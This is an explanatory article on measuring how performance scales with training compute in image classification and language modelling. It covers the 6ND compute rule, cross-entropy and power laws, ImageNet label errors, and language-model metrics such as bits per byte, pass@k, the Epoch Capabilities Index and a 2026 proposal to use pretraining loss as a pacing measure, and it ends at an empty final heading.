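# Measuring how much performance extra training compute buys in image classification and language modelling

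## What is being measured, and why forecasters want it

Neural scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate a neural network's performance to the resources used to train it, including computation. Since about 2010, developers have trained networks with rapidly growing amounts of computation, and the larger runs have mostly produced image classifiers that mislabel fewer photographs and language models that predict text more accurately and answer more exam questions correctly. Researchers measure how much performance improves with computation by training families of models at different scales and fitting curves to the results. Forecasters of AI want these measurements because future computation is much easier to predict than future ability.

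### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Training starts with random values. In the forward pass, software runs an example, such as a photograph, through the network, multiplying it by the parameters to get an output, such as a probability for each possible label. The software then calculates the loss, a single number that measures the error. In the backward pass, it works back through the network to find which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss. It then updates every parameter slightly and repeats the cycle with new examples. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained most of their models for 250,000 such updates, each on 512 passages of text.

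Language models take in text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. Kaplan and colleagues used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It turned their 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Developers train a modern language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then makes the model usable, partly through further training on chosen examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

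Most scaling research concerns pretraining, which for a long time used nearly all the training computation. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, took only 3.75% as much computation as pretraining. Later models may well have used a larger share for reinforcement learning. Even so, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that performance after reinforcement learning is predictable from pretraining loss.

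### Training compute and the 6ND rule

Training compute, written C, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two real numbers. (FLOP/s, with the slash, is a speed.) Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, has the largest public collection of estimates. Its definition, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* reproduces, covers pretraining and fine-tuning in the final training run but not the experiments that came before. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, but probably used more to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included.

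For a language model with N parameters trained on D tokens, there is a handy shortcut:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter. For every token, the forward pass uses each of the N parameters in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. The backward pass takes about twice as many, 4N, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the operations per token that grow with the length of the passage, because they are a small part of the total except in narrow models processing long passages.

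The standard worked example is Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

They aimed to match the compute budget of an earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, which they put at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, so the shortcut is accurate to within about 2%. It is less accurate for Gopher itself, where 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, about 12% too low. That is a small error in this field, where even Epoch's "confident" estimates have an error band of threefold in either direction.

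### The two tasks

Work on images has relied heavily on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest on a fixed portion of it. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they gathered photographs for the contest from Flickr and other search engines, and paid crowd workers to check them against 1,000 categories, none of which contains another. Each photograph has exactly one correct label. The version in common use dates from 2012 and, according to ImageNet, has 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per category), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so contestants must submit their answers to a server for scoring.

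The language task is next-token prediction. It needs no crowd workers to label the data, because the text already contains the right answers. This is a large part of why language models could grow so quickly.

Few people care about next-token prediction for its own sake, so researchers also test trained models on other tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues tested Chinchilla on a set typical of the period, including LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, and MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects on which random guessing scores 25%. The model receives a few solved examples as text, then the question, and the researchers score its continuation. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU and Gopher scored 60.0%, with practically the same training compute. Chinchilla did better mainly because its developers used that compute to train a smaller model on more data, so C alone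 does not determine performance.

### Cross-entropy loss

Both kinds of network are usually trained to minimise a loss called cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat down" and the model, having read "The", must predict the next three tokens in turn.

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
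|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| sat | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| down | 0.125 | 2.079 |

The average of the last column is 1.386, and that is the loss, in units called nats per token. A model that put a probability of exactly one quarter on every correct token would have the same loss. (The exponential of the loss is therefore 4, a figure known as the perplexity.)

Lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would score zero, while one that gave all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would score about 10.8. Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the model had given "down" a probability of 0.001, that one token would have added 6.9 to the sum. The loss for ImageNet is calculated the same way, with the correct label in place of the next token, and giving all 1,000 categories equal probability produces a loss of 6.9.

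### Power laws on log-log axes

The relation that researchers most often fit between loss and compute is a power law,

y = aC^(−γ)

where y is the loss, a is a constant and γ is the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − γ log C, the equation of a straight line with slope −γ. So if both axes of a graph are logarithmic, meaning that each equal step along an axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, a power law appears as a straight line.

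Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.050 to the loss of language models that made the best use of their compute. Converted into FLOP, their formula gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss (nats per token) | log₁₀ of compute | log₁₀ of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 4.69 | 15 | 0.671 |
| 10¹⁷ | 3.73 | 17 | 0.571 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.96 | 19 | 0.471 |
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 21 | 0.371 |

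In the two right-hand columns, the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.1 each time the logarithm of compute rises by 2, which gives a straight line with a slope of −0.05. The same data look much less encouraging in the two left-hand columns. The first hundredfold increase in compute takes almost 1 nat off the loss, and the third, which uses ten thousand times as much compute, takes off about 0.6. A straight line on log-log axes represents steeply diminishing returns, which are easy to overlook.

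For a pure power law, the slope is also the elasticity, the percentage change in loss for a one percent change in compute. The line cannot continue forever, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged, because text is never perfectly predictable, so the loss must level off above zero.

### From budgets to forecasts

Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers usually know their compute budget before training starts, because they know how many chips they have and how long they are willing to run them. Outsiders can estimate it from the dollar budget. Epoch AI converts between dollars and FLOP using a chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed a training run achieves, and the hourly rental price of a chip. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. With Nvidia's H800, whose peak is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the 15% to 35% utilisation that Epoch assumes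 for pretraining, this gives between 2.7 × 10²⁵ and 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Budgets and chips have also followed fairly steady trends. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips have delivered about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year since 2023. The product of these two rates is a little over five, which roughly matches the growth in compute.

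If compute grows fivefold a year and the exponent in the power law is 0.05, loss falls by about 8% a year even with no improvement in methods. Over five years, fourfold and sixfold annual growth would increase compute by about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold, but the predicted falls in loss are 29% and 36%. A stable link between compute and performance therefore lets forecasters turn a spending forecast into a capability forecast, and when the exponent is small, errors in the spending forecast have less effect on the predicted loss. Forecasters must still work out what a 36% lower loss would let a model do, which is difficult.

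The alternative is to ask people for predictions. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score any model would reach by June 2023 was 63.4%. Chinchilla exceeded that score in 2022. A forecast from compute alone would not have predicted Chinchilla's lead over Gopher either, since the two models had the same compute budget.

In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI tested how well compute projections hold up by starting from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and applying growth of four to five times a year. This gave 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, which matches Epoch's own estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for that model well. But the test is weak, because the growth rate came from data that included the models it was meant to predict. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch found growth rates from three to seven times a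 year, which give projections for GPT-4 that span a factor of ten.

Extending the same calculation to September 2026 gives about 2 to 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The highest estimate at that date, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data. That is below the range and implies growth of only about 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3. GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, which makes growth since then look slower, and about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, many of them the newest and strongest. Some of the shortfall could also be a real slowdown.

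There are reasons to expect growth in training compute to slow eventually. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and argues that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense. Frontier models would reach that limit around 2027 on current trends. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Training compute cannot keep growing at twice that rate unless training runs take up an ever larger share of the world's chips.

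Compute is also a weaker guide to who is ahead than one might expect. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each of those models therefore used at most about a ninth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

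The bigger worry for a forecaster is that the link between compute and performance may shift. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers adopt pretraining loss as a common measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a trend to these figures and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Steady growth in compute along a fixed power law would not have produced this acceleration.

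## Choosing a metric for image classification

Several metrics could go on the vertical axis of a compute curve for image classification, and the choice affects the result. As compute increases, the same models' improvement can seem to speed up on one metric and slow down on another.

### Accuracy, error and log-odds

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first guess matches the label. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the label is among the model's five likeliest classes, so a model isn't penalised for ranking the wrong breed of terrier just above the right one. Top-5 accuracy also gets close to 100% sooner, which leaves less room to measure improvement. The best model tested in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) scored 83% top-1 and 96% top-5, so later models could improve by at most about 17 points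 on top-1 and 4 on top-5.

Top-1 error is one minus top-1 accuracy, so it contains the same information, but researchers usually plot it on a logarithmic axis, where halving the error always covers the same distance. The log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)) for accuracy p, stretch the scale near 0% and 100% accuracy. At 90% accuracy, a model gets nine images right for each one it gets wrong, so its log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.20. At 95%, the ratio is 19 to 1 and the log-odds are about 2.94.

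| Change in accuracy | Points gained | Fall in error | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 5 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 50% | 0.70 |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% is the same gain in percentage points as raising it from 50% to 55%, but almost four times the gain in log-odds. A forecaster who plots accuracy will see progress slow near the top of the scale, but may see no slowdown when plotting error or log-odds.

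Plotted against the logarithm of compute, accuracy has to bend, because it cannot pass 100%. It typically traces an S, with a fairly straight stretch in the middle. Error can follow a straight line on log-log axes for good models but not for very weak ones, since error cannot exceed 100% either. Log-odds have no limit in either direction, so a straight line is at least possible throughout. If the log-odds equal a + b ln C, then

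(1 − p)/p = e^(−a) C^(−b)

and the ratio of wrong to right answers follows a power law. When p is close to 1, that ratio is nearly the error rate, so for accurate models a power law in error and a straight line in log-odds amount to much the same thing.

Some evidence favours a stretched scale. Recht and colleagues compared models' scores on two test sets and got better fits with a probit scale, which converts accuracy using the normal distribution and looks much like log-odds. They also sketched a possible reason. Suppose each model has a skill s, each image has a difficulty d drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − d), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The model's probit accuracy is then (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1), a linear function of its skill. They present this as an illustration, not as the true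 explanation.

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) fitted ImageNet error against compute, measured as the number of operations in one pass through the network. A power law explained more of the variation than a form in which computation grows exponentially with performance, though both fits were statistically significant.

### Cross-entropy, few-shot and zero-shot accuracy

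Accuracy doesn't measure a model's confidence. If the right label comes top with a probability of 0.4 in one model and 0.9 in another, both predictions count as correct, but their cross-entropy losses on that image are 0.92 and 0.11. Loss can therefore keep falling while accuracy stays the same, which makes loss the smoother quantity to fit.

It has two drawbacks. Public lists of ImageNet results give accuracy and not loss, so outsiders seldom have the numbers. Loss is also very sensitive to bad labels, because a model pays heavily for being confidently right about a mislabelled image. If one label in twenty were wrong and the model gave each of those a probability of 0.001, they would add 0.35 to the average loss. Nor can the loss reach zero when labels are arbitrary: if an image could equally well carry either of two labels, the best possible expected loss on it is ln 2, or 0.69. (Curve-fitters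 handle this with a term for irreducible loss.)

Few-shot accuracy measures what a pretrained network can do after training on a handful of labelled images per class. In linear probing, researchers freeze the network and train only a final linear layer on its features, usually with all the labels. Both measure the quality of what the network learned in pretraining. Scores start lower, which leaves more room to improve, but the ranking can depend on how many labels the models get. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), the pretraining method S4L-Rotation is 2.3 points ahead of another, S4L-Exemplar, with all of ImageNet's labels but 0.8 points behind with a tenth of them. Even a tenth is about 128 images per class, far more than a few-shot test uses.

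A zero-shot classifier uses no ImageNet labels for training. In the approach of CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, one network turns the image into a vector v and another turns a phrase such as "an image of a tiger" into a vector w for each class. The probability of class y, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) sets out, is

p(y) = exp(v·w_y/τ) / Σ_j exp(v·w_j/τ)

where all the vectors have length one and τ is a constant that controls how confident the probabilities are. Zero-shot accuracy thus depends on how well the model connects pictures with words, as well as on how well it sees. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compared three ways of training such models. On a large dataset they came out level under linear probing, but the two contrastive methods, which train a model to tell matching captions from mismatched ones, were ahead on zero-shot accuracy.

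Chatbots that accept images need a further step: matching their free-form answers to the 1,000 classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that the choice of method can obscure real differences. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, scored 43.4% when they gave it the class list and required an exact match, and 62.0% when they let it answer freely and took the class name closest in meaning. An 18.6-point difference due to the evaluation method would hide the effect of extra compute in most compute curves.

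### Wrong and ambiguous labels

ImageNet's original labels have flaws that affect any of these metrics calculated from them. The crowd workers who checked the labels only had to confirm that a picture contained the class the organisers had searched for, not list what else was in it, so a photograph of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse got whichever label matched the search. A few classes are also practically identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

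In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a trained classifier to flag 5,440 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as possibly mislabelled, then showed each flagged image to five crowd workers. For 2,916 images, or 5.83% of the validation set, fewer than three workers agreed with the given label. Of these, 1,428 had a clear replacement label. The others showed several classes, showed none, or divided the workers. Nobody checked the images that the classifier had not flagged, so 5.83% is a lower bound on the share of images with label errors.

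Beyer and colleagues tried to find every valid label for each image. They collected proposals from a range of models, kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it, and asked five people about each of the remaining 24,889 images. Under their metric, ReaL accuracy, a model's top prediction is correct if it matches any of the accepted labels. The original labels scored 90.02%, and two models of the time, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored slightly higher.

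"Are we done with ImageNet?" also found that progress on the original labels had become a worse guide to progress on the new ReaL labels. Among the less accurate half of the models it tested, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy; among the more accurate half, it went with 0.51. The same pattern appears in log-odds, which suggests that it isn't just a result of ReaL scores being higher and having less room to rise. Between AlexNet (2012) and ResNet-50 (2015), the models' scores imply a ReaL gain of 1.17 log-odds units for each unit gained on the original labels. Between the later NASNet-A Large and Noisy Student, they imply a gain of only 0.65.

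A likely reason is that strong models learn the annotators' habits. Most "desktop computer" images also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. Picking at random among the valid labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time.

The most thorough relabelling is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026). In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, they trained seven annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images, with model predictions as optional hints. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. They found more than one class in a third of the images, compared with 11% to 22% in earlier studies. The annotators were not wildlife experts, so some of the new labels will be wrong too.

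If the relabelling is broadly right, the original label is valid for 43,964 images, or 88% of the set, which is the highest score a model can get by giving only correct answers. To score 91%, a model has to reproduce at least 1,500 wrong labels, so the last few points on the classic benchmark mostly measure how well a model reproduces labelling errors.

Models can score much higher when graders accept any valid label. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent mistake that two top models made on a 20,000-image subset with multiple labels per image. The better model had a top-1 accuracy of 90.9% on the original labels and 98.6% after the review, so its error was 9.1% by the first measure and 1.4% by the second. The best human in an earlier test scored 97.4%. A person would still find about a third of the model's remaining errors obviously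 wrong.

### New test sets

Researchers had also been tuning models against the same 50,000 images for years, which could have inflated the scores. To check, Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection process and built ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs from Flickr. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points. The ranking of the models barely changed, however, and the scores followed a line:

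new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

If researchers had been overfitting to the old images, later models should have gained less accuracy on the new images than on the old ones, giving a slope below 1. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new photographs were slightly harder. As evidence, they built three versions of the test set that differed in how readily crowd workers had recognised the class in each photograph. All three had carefully checked labels, yet average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below that on the original test set to 2.1 points above it. The level of accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows how the images were chosen.

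The slope above 1 also depends partly on the units. AlexNet scored 56.5% on the old images and 44.0% on the new ones, while PNASNet, a later model and the most accurate on the old images, scored 82.9% and 72.2%. In percentage points, PNASNet's advantage is larger on the new images (28.2 against 26.4). But its error is 61% lower than AlexNet's on the old images and only 50% lower on the new ones, and its advantage in log-odds shrinks from 1.32 to 1.20. A power law fitted to error would have a smaller exponent on ImageNet-V2, even with the same models and compute.

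Other replacements change the kind of image on purpose. ImageNet-A collects photographs that earlier models got wrong, ImageNet-R has toys, drawings and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch has sketches, and ObjectNet shows objects in unusual settings. They test how well models cope with unfamiliar conditions, and scores usually have more room to improve. But their labels seem to be worse than ImageNet's. Volkov and colleagues found that, when two very different models agreed on an image, the official label in ImageNet-V2 disagreed with them about twice as often as Volkov and colleagues' own corrected labels did in ImageNet. They estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNet-V2 are wrong, and at least 2,861 of the 50,889 in ImageNet-Sketch.

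### Scores in 2025 and 2026

*Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) reports that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet rose from 56% for AlexNet in 2012 to 90.2% for Meta Pseudo Labels in 2021. In January 2026, the best result in OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*, a public list of published scores, was still the 91.0% that Google's CoCa reached in May 2022. Accuracy under linear probing is still rising, and *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a new record of 89.3%.

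Volkov and colleagues tested current models on both sets of labels:

| Model | How it classifies | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Zero-shot, from class names | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Free-form answer, matched to a class | 72.5% | 77.6% |

EVA-02's score here does not mean it has beaten CoCa, because these scores leave out images with no valid class and treat near-identical classes as interchangeable, which makes the test a little easier. Correcting the labels adds almost nothing to the score of EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet, but adds five points to that of GPT-5.4, which had less opportunity to learn the annotators' habits. GPT-5.4 almost certainly took far more compute to train than EVA-02, so on a graph that mixed the two kinds of model, compute would appear to make image classification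 worse.

Saturation also distorts slopes within a single model family. Suppose that the true error halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and that another 8% of images have labels that no model can predict.

| Relative compute | True error | Measured error | Log-log slope since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 24% | |
| 10 | 8% | 16% | −0.18 |
| 100 | 4% | 12% | −0.12 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | −0.08 |
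| 10,000 | 1% | 9% | −0.05 |

The true slope is constant at −0.30, but the measured slope starts at just over half that and keeps shrinking, so the slope of a fitted straight line would depend mainly on which models were included. Using log-odds does not help, because the measured accuracy still levels off at 92%.

### Matching the metric to the purpose

Cross-entropy is the best metric for a scaling experiment on one family of models, provided that the fitted curve includes a floor. Historical comparisons have to use top-1 accuracy because that is what papers report. It is sensible to convert accuracy to error or log-odds before fitting, and to distrust any slope that depends on scores above about 88%. For today's strongest models, accuracy on corrected labels that accept any valid answer is much more informative than top-1 accuracy on the original labels.

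Few-shot accuracy and linear probing are suited to testing whether extra pretraining compute produces features that can be reused on other tasks. Zero-shot accuracy is suited to comparing general-purpose models, as long as everyone uses the same class names and scoring method. Anyone deploying a classifier should probably measure the error rate on their own images, because those are the errors that will affect them, and results on ImageNet-V2 show how much accuracy can change when only the selection of photographs changes. The elasticity of performance with respect to compute will differ between these metrics, so an elasticity is not much use unless the metric is reported with it.

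## Choosing a metric for language modelling

Language modelling involves much the same choice as image classification, between a smooth training loss and the test scores that people care about more. But a language model's loss also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss per token. If a text has T tokens and the model gave the t-th one a probability of p_t, then

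perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p_t)

Log-perplexity is the same as the loss, and most of the "perplexity" figures in recent news are log-perplexities. The difference between perplexity and log-perplexity matters when calculating an elasticity. A 10% fall in loss from 3.0 to 2.7 reduces perplexity by 26%, while a 10% fall from 1.0 to 0.9 reduces it by less than 10%. The elasticity of perplexity is the elasticity of loss multiplied by the loss itself, so perplexity does not follow a power law if loss does.

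Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, which have a physical meaning. As Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains, −log₂ p is the smallest number of bits that can store a token so that anyone with the same model can recover it. Existing coding methods come within a couple of bits of the total even for long texts. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, and the size of the compressed file is a fair basis for comparison however many tokens the text contains. Dividing that size by the length of the original text gives bits per byte:

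bits per byte = (loss per token ÷ ln 2) × (tokens ÷ bytes)

In the earlier example, "The cat sat down", the model gave the last three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which contribute 1, 2 and 3 bits to the loss, or 6 in total. If another tokenizer splits "down" into "do" and "wn", and the model gives these probabilities of 1/4 and then 1/2, the whole word still has a probability of 1/8 and the total is still 6 bits, but the average is over four tokens instead of three. The loss drops from 1.386 to 1.040 nats per token and the perplexity from 4 to 2.83, although the model predicts the text no better than before. The predicted text is 13 bytes long, including spaces, so both tokenizers give 0.46 bits per byte.

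Loss per token can even rank two models the wrong way round. Here are two invented models tested on the same million bytes of English:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 200,000 |
| Loss (nats per token) | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Perplexity | 7.39 | 11.02 |
| Compressed size (bits) | 721,000 | 692,000 |
| Bits per byte | 0.721 | 0.692 |

Model B's loss per token is 20% higher, but it compresses the text into 4% less space. Its tokens are longer, so each one is harder to predict, but the text contains fewer of them.

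Within one family of models, the choice between loss per token and bits per byte hardly matters. If every model uses the same tokenizer and test text, converting to bits per byte multiplies all the losses by the same constant, which moves a line on log-log axes up or down without changing its slope. Problems arise when a curve mixes families or when a developer changes tokenizer partway along it.

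Scores in bits per byte still depend on the choice of text. Computer code is full of repetition and fixed syntax, so it is usually easier to predict than prose, and a model can improve much faster on one kind of text than on another. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures perplexity separately on 546 domains of text.

### Scores on questions and tasks

Multiple-choice accuracy is the simplest downstream metric, and it has a floor and a ceiling. MMLU has 15,908 questions with four options each, according to *Evaluation*, a tutorial on language models. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, while smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU scores therefore didn't reveal any improvement from extra compute among the smaller models.

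At the top of the scale, about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so Understanding AI, a newsletter, puts the highest legitimate score at around 93%. Since guessing scores 25%, the usable range is about 68 points. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and developers have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. Rescaling the scores so that guessing counts as zero makes the low end easier to read (GPT-3's 43.9% becomes 25.2%), but it can't recover differences between models that were all guessing.

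Other tests have the model write out its answer. Under exact match, the answer counts only if it is identical to the reference answer, so a correct answer in the wrong format fails, as does a long answer with any part wrong. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of an exact match is then q¹⁰. Increasing q from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the score from 11% to 35%, and increasing it to 0.99 raises the score to 90%. Steady improvement on each token can therefore look like a sudden late jump on the benchmark.

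Evaluators can reduce this problem. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes software that extracts the answer from a longer reply before checking it, and a medical test in which another language model grades free-text replies against a rubric. The choice of grader then becomes part of the metric, so scores from different graders shouldn't be plotted on the same curve.

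For programming, an evaluator can run the code. HumanEval consists of 164 Python problems, each with an average of 7.7 tests that a solution must pass. Its metric is pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If an evaluator collects n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all fail. With 4 passes in 20 attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 72%. A different model might solve a fifth of the problems every time and the rest never, in which case both figures would be 20%. Two models can thus tie on pass@1 and be far apart on pass@5, and any comparison across training compute has to keep k the same. HumanEval is also small. With 164 problems, the standard error of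 a score near 50% is about 4 points, more than many single steps up a compute curve would produce.

A smoother option is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This is in effect cross-entropy restricted to the answer's tokens, so it can show improvement that accuracy misses, such as a rise from 0.20 to 0.38 when a wrong option is still more probable. It suits experiments on base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. It is harder to use with reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning that the model wrote first. Developers of closed models also seldom reveal probabilities.

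### Combining benchmarks into one index

No single benchmark covers the whole range from GPT-3 to the models of 2026, so a long historical curve needs some way to join tests together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It gives each model m an ability A_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope s_b, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The predicted score is

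score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_b(A_m − D_b)))

The log-odds of a correct answer are s_b(A_m − D_b). Software fits all the abilities (A_m), difficulties (D_b) and slopes (s_b) together, so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

No model has to take every benchmark, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, as long as other models connect them. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that a linking model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. Its log-odds are 2 and 0, so the hard benchmark is 2 units harder. If model X scores 73% on the easy benchmark, its ability is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. If model Y scores 50% on the hard benchmark, its ability equals that benchmark's difficulty, which is 2 units above the easy benchmark's. Y is therefore 1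 unit ahead of X.

Only differences between ability and difficulty affect the predictions, so the numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes every other score. Percentage changes in the index are therefore meaningless, as is an elasticity of ECI with respect to compute. A rise from 130 to 143 is 10%, but if Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the same improvement would be 43%. The sensible figure to quote is points gained per tenfold increase in compute.

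Using one number also means treating ability as a single quantity. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model specialised in programming, has a lower ECI than Llama 2-7B, a much smaller general model (96 against 98, with wide and overlapping intervals), though anyone choosing between them for programming would expect the opposite order.

### Pachocki's case for loss

The choice of a main metric from among these became a public argument in November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed loss. In his view, pretraining trains a compressor, a model's intelligence comes from that compressor, and most other techniques only make use of it. On this view, researchers should track progress in compression, and new abilities should follow from it.

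The losses he published with the proposal come from 13 base models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed body of held-out text from its own codebase, as Cotra and Denain describe. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Going from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the geometric mean probability of the correct next token from 37% to 47%, and it would shrink the compressed code by 23%.

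Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and wants developers to agree on common limits, based partly on loss, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models better. The weak point is the link between a loss and a particular ability. OpenAI can mark the mathematics on its graph only because it has already happened. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

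Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki himself names: losses are hard to compare between companies, they are detached from evaluations that anyone could act on, they leave out progress made after pretraining, and the irreducible loss is unknown. This last difficulty makes it hard to judge the size of an improvement. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 on this text would remove 38% of the reducible loss if the irreducible loss were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30.

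The measurements may also be misleading. The held-out sample is small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general improvement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase questions whether OpenAI corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would appear to have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That error would be larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

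### Kaplan's reply

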